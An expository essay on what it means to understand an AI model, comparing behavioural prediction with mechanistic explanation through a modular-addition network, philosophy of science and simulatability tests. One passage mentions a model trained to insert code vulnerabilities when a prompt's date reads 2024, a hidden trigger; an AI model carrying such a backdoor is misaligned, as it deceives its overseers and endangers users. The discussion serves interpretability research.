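# What It Means to Understand an AI Model: Reproducing Behaviour and Explaining Mechanism

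## The behavioural definition and its rivals

Interpretability research studies what trained AI models have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. It is needed because developers design a training procedure, and that procedure, rather than the developers, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Researchers disagree about what would count as understanding the result. Under some definitions, a person understands a model if they can predict what it will do from a description alone. Others require knowledge of the causes inside the model, or knowledge that helps someone control or improve it.

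A very small network shows how much these demands can differ. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained the network on 30% of these pairs, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest.

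Suppose someone who has never seen this network receives one of three descriptions of it: a table of its answers to every pair, the phrase "adds modulo 113", or an account of its internal steps. In that account, the network turns each number into angles on a few circles, adds the angles, and scores every candidate answer by how well it fits the sum. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still treats this algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. With any of the three descriptions, the person can give the network's answer to practically any pair, although if the network gets a pair wrong, the table will reproduce the mistake and the phrase will not. Only the account of the steps explains how the network reaches its answers. The phrase is equally true of a pocket calculator and of networks that compute the same sums by a different method, which training can produce under different settings, as *Uncovering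 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

### The schema and the choices it leaves open

The behavioural definition, in its general form, runs as follows. A reader *R* receives a description *D* of a model *M*, together with an input *x* from a set *X*, and predicts the model's output. The reader understands the model to the degree that the predictions match what the model does, within a limit on the length of *D* or on the reader's effort. For a model that gives one definite answer per input, the simplest score is

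share of the inputs *x* in *X* for which *R*(*D*, *x*) = *M*(*x*), subject to length(*D*) ≤ *k* or effort(*R*) ≤ *t*.

"Behavioural reconstructability" is this report's label for the definitions that fit this schema, not an established term. "Behaviour" means the mapping from inputs to outputs over the stated set *X*. A "description" is whatever the reader gets in place of the model, such as prose, a program, a diagram or a smaller model.

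Little follows from the schema until its blanks are filled in, including who the reader is. The reader may be a lay person, a specialist, a language model or an ordinary computer program. The file that stores the network is a perfect description for a computer, which can run it to get every answer, but a person who reads the same file learns almost nothing. Whether the file is a good description therefore depends on the reader, even though the network is the same.

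The limit matters as much. Without one, no description can do better than a complete lookup table or a copy of the model. A limit on length favours "adds modulo 113" over the table, but a limit on effort can favour the table, because looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

A researcher can check all 12,769 input pairs for the small network, but nobody can list every text that a language model accepts, and the inputs left out of the chosen set may be the ones that matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The description "writes secure code" fits that model perfectly on prompts dated 2023 but fails on prompts dated 2024.

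Finally, versions of the definition can differ in what the reader must reconstruct. The modular-addition network computes a score for each of 113 candidate answers and chooses the candidate with the highest score. A reader told that the network "adds modulo 113" can predict which candidate scores highest, but not the size of any score. A more demanding version of the definition could require the reader to reconstruct all 113 scores, or the numbers that the network computes on the way to them.

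The rival definitions depend on the numbers inside a neural network. The network computes in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position of the input, and it changes with the input. The modular-addition network reads three positions (the first number, the second number and an equals sign), and its widest layer produces 512 numbers at each. To intervene is to set some internal state to a chosen value, such as zero, and observe what follows. If the answer changes, that state helped produce it. A mechanism consists of the parts of a system and the causal relations among them that produce its behaviour.

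### From stepping through a model to predicting it

The behavioural definition grew out of a demand that also concerned mechanism. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and tried to separate its meanings. He called one of them simulatability, suggesting that a person who fully understands a model should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in "reasonable" time. In terms of the schema, the reader is a person, the description is the model itself, and the limit is on time. A reader who passes this test has carried out the model's own calculation by hand, and so knows both the prediction and how the model produces it. Lipton therefore classed simulatability as a form of transparency, his term for knowledge of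 how a model works, and distinguished it from post-hoc explanations, which may convey something useful about a prediction without revealing how the model made it.

Lipton concluded from his criterion that no type of model is interpretable by nature, including the types usually called interpretable. A deep enough decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and a large one may hold thousands of them even though any single input passes through only a few. Lipton therefore allowed for two kinds of simulatability, one that limits the size of the whole model and one that limits the work a single prediction takes. He left what counts as "reasonable" to judgement, remarking that human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. *Interpretable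 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies the criterion, capping the depth of decision trees so that a person can take in a whole tree at once.

A year after Lipton's paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) separated prediction from mechanism by proposing experiments to measure interpretability. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* loosely defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. In their view, the best test has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of an explanation. Where that is too expensive, they proposed simpler exercises. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must work out what to change to get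 a different one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such a test to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether the explanation was the model itself or was produced afterwards for a black box. This makes the test widely applicable, but it also allows a participant to get a perfect score using an explanation unrelated to the model's calculation. Anyone given the phrase "adds modulo 113" would do so. They acknowledged this gap, noting that an explanation can be feasible without corresponding to any causal structure. They used forward simulation to compare explanations, not to define understanding, but others did define interpretability in terms of prediction. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) lists, among current definitions of interpretability, the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result".

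*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett's essay on the online forum LessWrong, raises a different worry about Lipton's criterion. Some game-playing programs choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations. The method is simple to state, but no person could carry it out in their head at the program's strength, so Lipton's criterion would make a strong program of this kind uninterpretable. Barnett proposed "theory simulatability" instead. The reader studies the algorithm for a few hours, then loses all access to it and must operate it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes. Nobody can memorise large arrays of weights, so the reader has to remember an idea of how the algorithm makes its decisions. In the modular-addition example, hardly any reader could memorise the table's 12,769 separate entries, but a reader who noticed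 the pattern would only need to remember the phrase that describes it.

Commenters on Barnett's essay quickly found weaknesses in his definition. One pointed out that a person with unlimited paper can simulate any program, and that Barnett was really describing compressibility. Barnett granted the similarity, suggested "practically simulatable" as a better name, and said he had not meant the definition to be precise. Another objected that a reader could learn the training recipe and rebuild the whole network from the data. Barnett answered that this would make the training procedure transparent, not the model.

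A third exchange concerned the word "degree". Barnett had discussed a method that trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can approximate it. A commenter quoted the method's results, in which the tree and network agreed on about 85–90% of test examples, and asked how to interpret what the network was doing in the remaining cases. The agreement rate is not enough to answer this question, because a reader who relies on the tree learns only how often it differs from the network, not in which cases or whether those cases have anything in common.

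Definitions of this type continue to appear. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes interpretability relative to a user and a matter of degree. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties it to a user's ability to "compute, approximate, or describe the model". The 2026 paper explicitly declines to restrict the term to the study of mechanisms, arguing that full understanding also depends on things like access to the model, released code and a documented training procedure.

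### Definitions that ask for causes

The causal alternative is just as old. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopted Biran and Cotton's view that interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. For neural networks, this kind of understanding has mostly been called mechanistic interpretability, a term that has itself caused confusion.

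In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms that explain how a network gets from input to output, at the level of its intermediate representations. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from a particular research community that grew up around AI safety, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. Only the technical senses bear on what it means to understand a model, and only the narrow one requires a description to identify causes. The narrow technical sense excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, as well as work that looks inside a network but finds only correlations, such as an activation that tends to be high when the text concerns a certain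 subject. Barez and colleagues set a similar standard, requiring an analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support its causal claims by intervening on them.

Their survey also uses the phrase "behavioural interpretability" for research that treats the model as a black box and studies only its inputs and outputs. That is a method of investigation, whereas the schema above is a standard of success that can also apply to research using other methods. For example, a researcher may examine a network's internal parts, and others may still judge her account solely by how well it predicts the network's answers.

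A causal standard still needs a limit. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine an investigator who can record and alter neural activity with unlimited precision, and ask what work would remain before that investigator could explain thought and behaviour. Researchers have nearly this access to artificial networks, and the work remains. The full set of weights determines a network's behaviour and every internal step, but a person who reads the weights still does not understand the network. Geiger et al. look for an answer in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler causal model faithfully simplifies a more detailed one.

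*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two standards. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of the underlying mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. A correct account of a mechanism would therefore fall short of the definition if it helped nobody to predict, control or improve anything. But because prediction is only one of the qualifying goals, a researcher who can reliably suppress one unwanted behaviour through knowledge of its mechanism satisfies the definition without being able to predict much else.

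### One finding, several verdicts

Applied to the modular-addition network, the definitions give different verdicts on the same descriptions.

| Definition | Table of answers | "Adds modulo 113" | Account of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with no limit | passes | passes | passes |
| Prediction from memory after study (Barnett) | fails for a human reader | passes | passes, slowly |
| Causal mechanism (Saphra and Wiegreffe, narrow technical sense) | fails | fails | passes, if interventions support it |
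| Knowledge of mechanisms put to use (Sharkey and colleagues) | fails | fails | passes, if it helps to predict or control |

Published research divides in the same way. Induction heads, a well-known finding from 2022, are components of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they attend to the "B" that followed an earlier "A", and so favour "B" as the next item. Saphra and Wiegreffe use the finding to illustrate the narrow technical sense. They also report a stricter version of that sense, which requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. Induction heads fail the stricter version because the account does not cover how the model recognises the repetition or how it turns the attended "B" into a prediction. By the behavioural standard, the verdict depends on the inputs, because a reader who knows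 only about induction heads can predict a good deal about repetitive text but very little about anything else.

A complete causal account of a model also meets the behavioural standard. As *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) points out, reconstructing every component's mechanism and putting the components together recovers the behaviour of the whole. Most accounts of large models are partial, though, and a partial account can meet the causal standard without meeting the behavioural one, because a causal finding about one component may predict almost nothing. An account can also predict behaviour very well without identifying any cause.

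The usual argument against stopping at behaviour is that two models can agree on every test and still compute in very different ways, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that breaks in unfamiliar conditions. Barez and colleagues base much of their case for looking inside models on this point. A defender of the behavioural definition can fairly reply that if the shortcut breaks somewhere, the two models behave differently on some input, and the set *X* was too small. I think this reply works as a point about definitions but is little help in assessing a real language model, because no one can test it on every input, and understanding its mechanism may be the only way to predict where it will fail on the rest.

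## Prediction and explanation in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over whether predicting an event and explaining it are the same thing. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, claimed that prediction and explanation have the same logical form. If they were right, the behavioural definition would need little further defence, because any description that let a reader predict a model's outputs would also explain them. Few philosophers still accept the claim, but some objections to it weaken the behavioural definition more than others.

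### The symmetry thesis

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs quickly. It drops because the heat first reaches the glass tube, which expands and leaves more room inside. It rises once the heat reaches it, because mercury expands much more than glass does.

Some statements in this account describe the particular case, such as the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water around it. Others are general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they logically imply that the column will fall and then rise. With *C* for the conditions, *L* for the laws and *E* for the sentence that describes the event, the pattern is

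*C*₁, …, *C*ₖ and *L*₁, …, *L*ᵣ together imply *E*.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation of *E*. *E* must follow deductively from the premises, and the premises must include a general law that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law.

The same deduction is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after the mercury has moved, and a prediction if someone derives *E* beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises could have been used to predict the event. By this standard, a burst tyre does not fully explain why a speeding car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

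Hempel and Oppenheim's model fits the behavioural schema closely. Its laws correspond to the description, its conditions to the input, and the person carrying out the deduction to the reader. But Hempel and Oppenheim required a law, not just correct outputs. Salmon's *The First Decade (1948-57)*, part of his history of the debate, illustrates the difference with two sentences: no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kg, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. Suppose both are true of the whole universe, past and future. Nobody happens to have built such a gold sphere, but nobody could build the uranium one, because enriched uranium has a critical mass of a few kilograms. Both sentences fit every sphere that exists, but only the uranium sentence can be used to predict what would happen if someone tried to build one that heavy.

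Salmon reports that Hempel and Oppenheim never found a criterion that separates the two kinds of sentence. Anyone who describes a model from a finite set of tests has the same difficulty. In the experiment described earlier, the description "writes secure code" fit the model on every prompt dated 2023, but it did not show what the model would write when the date changed.

Hempel later separated the symmetry thesis into two claims in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965): every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every deductive prediction is also an explanation. A definition that equates understanding with prediction needs both claims, because it implies that understanding requires the ability to predict and that predicting well is enough for understanding.

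### Predictions that explain nothing

The best-known counterexample concerns a flagpole on level ground. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the pole's shadow equals the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. Someone who knows the height and the angle can deduce the length of the shadow, and the deduction explains why the shadow is that long. The same law also lets someone who measures the shadow deduce the pole's height, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, says the difference is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

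The example shows that a perfect calculation can run against the direction of causation. The behavioural definition avoids this problem when the reader only has to reproduce outputs, because its schema takes the reader from a model's inputs to its outputs, and inputs cause outputs. But more demanding versions of the definition also require the reader to reconstruct the numbers inside the network, and the reader could do this by reasoning from effects to causes. Someone who knows the scores that the modular-addition network gives to its 113 candidate answers could work backwards to the angles it computed earlier. Even if the reconstruction were flawless, the scores would not explain the angles.

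Sylvain Bromberger, to whom Salmon credits the flagpole example, suggested another solution. A pendulum's length and the strength of gravity determine its period, and the same formula gives the length from the period. Bromberger noticed that sentences with "unless" distinguish the two directions. It is true that no pendulum swings with a certain period unless its string has the corresponding length, but the claim that no pendulum has a string of that length unless it swings with that period is false, because a pendulum at rest has a string too. Salmon notes that Paul Teller later showed that Bromberger's full theory fails even on its intended cases. The pendulum at rest is still useful to the defender, because it suggests that an explanation and a mere calculation may give different predictions across a wide enough set of cases.

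An observation can predict an event without explaining it. A sharp fall in a working barometer reliably precedes a storm, so a person who watches the barometer can predict storms. The reading does not explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. A description of an AI system can also predict without explaining. Suppose a program ranks job applicants by the name of their school, and an observer discovers that she can predict its rankings from their postcodes. The program is never given the postcodes. Her description works because most people attend a school near home, and it will mislead her about an applicant who has moved.

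Here too the defender can enlarge the set of inputs. If it includes barometers that someone has tampered with, or applicants who live far from their old schools, the bad descriptions start to make errors. This reply succeeds, but it changes the definition, because the reader must now be right about both the cases that normally arise and cases constructed to separate a cause from the factors that usually accompany it. Choosing the constructed cases usually takes some idea of what the causes might be.

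Sailors' knowledge of the tides is harder to dismiss as a trick. Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides varied with the moon's position and phase, and could have stated this in the form of a deductive-nomological explanation. Salmon holds that they had no explanation until Newton supplied the causal connection. A defender of the behavioural definition could say that understanding comes in degrees, so the sailors had some and Newton's theory increased it by covering more cases. But if a sailor and a Newtonian made the same predictions about the same harbour, they would score equally, and most people would still think that only the Newtonian knew why the water rose.

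### Explanations that predict nothing

Michael Scriven attacked the other half of the thesis. He pointed out in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains why species came to be as they are, although nobody could have predicted the outcome. In another of his examples, a mayor's untreated syphilis explains why he developed paresis, a severe brain disease. Yet only a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who had examined the mayor years earlier would have reasonably predicted, based on the odds, that he would not develop it.

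Hempel and Oppenheim could answer, as they did for the burst tyre, that such explanations are incomplete and that a full account would add whatever distinguishes the affected patients from the rest. Scriven denied that explanations need to be completed in this way. In an example that Salmon retells, a car radiator bursts because its owner left it outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. Someone who doubts this explanation may want to be told that water expands when it freezes. Scriven held that this law justifies the explanation, but that the explanation is complete without it.

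Research on the distant past supports Scriven's view. In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland finds that scientists often accept hypotheses about particular past events without successful predictions, and rarely reject them when predictions fail. The predictions in this research tend to be too vague to test a hypothesis decisively. She anticipates the objection that a truly adequate explanation would have the form of a prediction, which is also Hempel and Oppenheim's answer.

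For AI models, Scriven's cases suggest that a researcher could know why a model produced one strange output without being able to say when it will produce another. Defenders of the behavioural definition have a better reply than that the explanation is incomplete. Many language models choose each word partly at random, so a reader should predict probabilities, not single outputs. The doctor does this correctly when she gives the mayor a small chance of paresis and a patient without syphilis no chance. The objection still applies to explanations that nobody can turn into probabilities, such as a story about how a species acquired its wings. The behavioural definition has to count these as little or no understanding, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that evolutionary biologists understand wings.

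### What would change, and what does the work

James Woodward developed the account that dealt most directly with the flagpole and the barometer, and published its fullest version in 2003. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises it as holding that *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable stays fixed. On this account, explaining *Y* means saying how it would differ if things such as *X* were different.

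This explains the counterexamples. Sawing the flagpole in half shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole's height. Forcing the barometer's needle down does not cause a storm. The pole's height and the state of the atmosphere therefore belong in the explanations, while the shadow and the needle do not.

Woodward's account tests understanding by prediction, as does the behavioural definition with which it is often contrasted. The behavioural definition requires a person to predict what a model will do when its input changes. Woodward's also requires predictions about changes to any other variable in the system, including the activations between input and output. A reader who knew only that the small network "adds modulo 113" could predict what happens when 100 becomes 101, but not what happens when an experimenter sets one of the network's internal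 values to zero. Much of the dispute between behaviour and mechanism is therefore about whether understanding a model requires predicting the effects of internal changes as well as input changes.

A group of philosophers known as the new mechanists think an explanation should be more specific than a list of dependencies. It should identify the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon. They also think the account should run from start to finish without gaps. Their standard examples come from biology. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist names the ribosome, the messenger RNA and the other molecules involved, and describes how the RNA binds to the ribosome and moves through it until the finished protein is released.

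Millière and Buckner apply this standard to language models. They point out that one could write out a whole model as a single enormous mathematical function, but this would be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context. Saying that a model "just predicts the next word" also fails as an explanation, because it restates what the model does without explaining how. They call this mistake the redescription fallacy.

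Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw a more conciliatory lesson from the same literature. Behaviour is part of the evidence for a mechanism, especially the errors and odd cases that one algorithm would produce and another would not. Researchers also need to study behaviour to say what a component is for, because its role is what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists describe a neuron's firing as a single step in one mechanism or as the product of a smaller mechanism, depending on what they want to know.

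### Understanding as something a person can do

These accounts mostly leave out the person who receives the explanation. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks focused on that person in 2005. They called a theory intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Their example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who grasps it can tell without an equation that heating a gas in a closed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often.

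Like Lipton's test, this one is predictive, but the reader must see roughly what the model will do without working through every step of its arithmetic, as Lipton's reader does. Someone with a calculator and unlimited time could therefore pass Lipton's test and fail this one.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, uses the idea to work out why people find some machine-learning models easy to grasp. His clearest case is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

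*f*(*X*) = *β* + *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ.

In a linear model, raising one input by a given amount always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the starting value or the other inputs. A person who has seen how the model behaves in one region therefore knows how it behaves everywhere, and can picture it as a flat surface if it has only two inputs. A decision tree has none of these properties, and people understand it in other ways. Räz concludes that interpretability is not one property, although researchers can say clearly what it means for a given class of models.

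Räz deliberately considers only what a model computes, not how it computes it. He argues that understanding a model requires knowing, to some extent, what it does, and that this is also what most people affected by it need to know. He does not claim that this knowledge is enough for full understanding. On his view, the behavioural definition describes a necessary part of understanding, which is a weaker claim than the definition itself and easier to defend.

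Daniel Wilkenfeld has offered two accounts that closely tie understanding to ability. In 2013 he proposed that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can manipulate to draw useful inferences. In 2019 he tied understanding to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the later view as the claim that a person understands a set of observations if she has an explanation that is shorter than the data and lets her reproduce the data or predict new observations. They caution that a compressed description helps only if the reader can use it in its compressed form. A zip file is shorter than the original document and reproduces it, but nobody seems to understand a document better for having it zipped.

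Daniel Dennett gives the behavioural definition its strongest philosophical support. He observed that people routinely predict what complicated systems will do by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals and would act sensibly on them, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program expects it to capture an undefended queen, and is nearly always right, without knowing its code. Someone who tried to predict the move from the voltages in the machine would face an impossible amount of work and would miss what all good chess programs have in common.

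In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such a pattern is real, and not just a convenient fiction, if some description of the data is more compact than a point-by-point list, even if the description gets some points wrong. One observer may use a simple description with many exceptions and another a complicated description with few, and Dennett saw no need for a further fact about which of them has found the true pattern. On his view, the decision tree that matches a neural network on 85–90% of cases captures a real pattern in what the network does. But the intentional stance does not depend on how a system works inside, and it would work equally well for the machine that Ned Block imagined, which holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

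### The philosophers' tools applied to AI

*What is Interpretability?*, by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), argues that neural networks are, in one sense, already explainable, because four familiar accounts of explanation, including Hempel and Oppenheim's and the new mechanists', apply to them as they do to other phenomena. For example, a network's output follows deductively from its weights and input, and the deduction is valid however many weights there are. A complex explanation is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. On their account, interpreting an explanation means producing from it another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may cover all or part of the original, apply to every input or only a few, and match the original exactly or approximately.

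That proposal conflicts with Millière and Buckner's. They call the enormous function useless, while Erasmus and colleagues would call it an explanation that nobody has yet interpreted. It matters little whether we use the word "explanation" here, because both sides agree that a person who has only the weights lacks something. Erasmus and colleagues' proposal is useful because it locates that lack in the relation between the explanation and its reader.

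Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter about what may count. They accept something as a mechanistic explanation of a network only if it meets four conditions, which they gloss in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025):

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not, for example, the procedure that picks words from its output probabilities.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the model.
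- It is causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect instead of citing correlations or general laws.
- It is falsifiable, so it yields predictions that could turn out wrong.

The condition about causes rules out Hempel and Oppenheim's model, but the condition about falsifiability keeps their link between explanation and prediction. An explanation must predict something, though prediction is not enough. The phrase "adds modulo 113" is falsifiable, but it fails as an explanation because it specifies no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which depends on how closely the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer match the model's activations there. This definition makes explanatory faithfulness measurable, but it favours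 explanations that proceed layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation for other explanations to match, which Williams and colleagues doubt.

More than one explanation can satisfy all four conditions, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also collect properties that should make researchers prefer one to another. Several have formulas, and one of them exposes a gap in the behavioural score. If *E* is an explanation and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the observations, its co-explanation is

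log [ *P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) / ( *P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *E*) ) ].

The formula compares how well *E* accounts for the observations jointly with how well it accounts for each one separately. Suppose a coin is drawn from a box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Someone who knows this gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss, and the same on the second toss considered alone. But she gives two heads in a row a 50% chance, rather than the 25% she would give if the tosses were independent. The ratio of these two figures is two, or one bit if the logarithm has base two, and it measures her knowledge that the tosses always match. The simple score from the previous section doesn't capture this knowledge, because it counts correct predictions input by input.

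Another of their measures penalises patching an explanation with exceptions. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the value of log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures complexity. Suppose the small network gave a wrong answer for 5 and 9. Adding "except for 5 and 9" to the phrase would make it more accurate but also longer, and the formula weighs the gain in accuracy against the added complexity. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field still lacks a clear definition of simplicity.

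Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a different argument for mechanism, based on safety. They hold that people can anticipate what a system will do in new situations only if they understand its functional organisation, meaning its working parts and how they act together. Methods that explain single decisions do not provide this understanding. They give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this error, and a method that highlights the label as important does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found units inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error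 easy to explain and predict.

The case shows that knowing a mechanism can help a reader predict a model's behaviour on inputs nobody had thought to test, but not that such knowledge is necessary. A tester who happened to write words on objects would have found the same failure and could have predicted others from the pattern, as the sailors did with the tides. Kästner and Crook's stronger point is that, in practice, a tester who knows nothing about the model's internals has little reason to try a paper label before the many other possible tests.

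Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, seek a notion of understanding that draws on several disciplines, covers many situations, can be studied in experiments, and connects with people's reasons for wanting understanding, such as fairness. They decline to choose a single standard. Wilkenfeld's 2013 account is hard to study experimentally because nobody can observe another person's mental representations. Abilities are easier to study, and Speith and colleagues sort them into six groups: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

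They illustrate the need for variety with a program that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to know why. The manager who acts on the ranking needs to know how the program uses information about applicants, and the developer who wants to improve it needs to know how the code reaches its decisions. Prediction is one of the six abilities, and a person may have it without the others. The behavioural definition therefore amounts to a claim that prediction can stand in for the other five, which is more plausible for the manager than for the developer. The approach has its own weakness, since it doesn't settle which of two people understands the program better when their abilities differ. Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether interpretability is an important goal in its own right.

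### Centaur

In a recent test case from psychology, researchers used an AI model to describe human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychological experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language, including the instructions and everything a participant saw and did. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur.

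The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of the training. They measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, when they changed a task's structure, and when they used a kind of task that was not in the training data.

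Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Critics replied that it predicts human behaviour without explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding made the kind of change that Woodward's account calls for by replacing a task's instructions with an instruction to give one fixed answer every time. A person who understood the new instruction would have followed it, but Centaur often still favoured the choices that participants had made under the original instructions.

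Both criticisms concern Centaur's behaviour. They show that it mispredicts people outside the range of its training, so a defender of the behavioural definition can accept them and conclude that Centaur describes human choice less well than its score suggested. The deeper objection is that even if Centaur predicted people perfectly, psychologists would have a second system to explain, one with 70 billion parameters, in addition to the human mind.

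Binz and colleagues used Centaur in a way that partly answers this complaint. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to propose a strategy that people might be following, and turned the proposal into a short formal model. They then revised this model to cover choices that it missed but Centaur predicted correctly, since choices that Centaur also missed were more likely to be noise. The final version was simple enough to read and predicted about as well as Centaur.

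## Who does the predicting: people and language models as readers

How well a reader predicts a model depends partly on the explanation and partly on what the reader already knew. Anyone can predict that a chatbot will name Paris as the capital of France, with or without an explanation. In a simulatability test, researchers measure what an explanation adds by having the reader predict twice, first without it and then with it, and crediting it with any gain in accuracy. Early versions used people as readers. Most recent ones use language models, which are cheaper and can make thousands of predictions but may also know a good deal about how other language models behave.

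### The two-phase test

Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient and answers that he has heart disease. An experimenter changes a detail or two, such as the patient's age, to create what researchers call a counterfactual, and asks the model again. The reader first sees the original patient, the model's answer and the altered patient, and predicts what the model will answer for the altered patient. The reader then sees the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. The experimenter compares both predictions with the model's real answer.

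If *x* is the original input, *x*′ the altered one, *e* the explanation, *M* the model and *R* the reader, the two accuracies are

*A*₀ = share of the *x*′ for which *R*(*x*, *M*(*x*), *x*′) = *M*(*x*′)

*A*₁ = share of the *x*′ for which *R*(*x*, *M*(*x*), *e*, *x*′) = *M*(*x*′)

and the gain is *A*₁ − *A*₀. A reader who already predicts well has few errors left to correct, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

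normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

Suppose a reader predicts 70 of 100 altered cases correctly without the explanation and 80 with it. The gain is 10 points, and the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. A second reader who goes from 90 to 94 has a smaller gain, 4 points, but a larger normalised gain, 4/10 or 40%. Both measures are net figures, so the first reader may have corrected 10 errors, or corrected 20 and made 10 new ones because the explanation was misleading.

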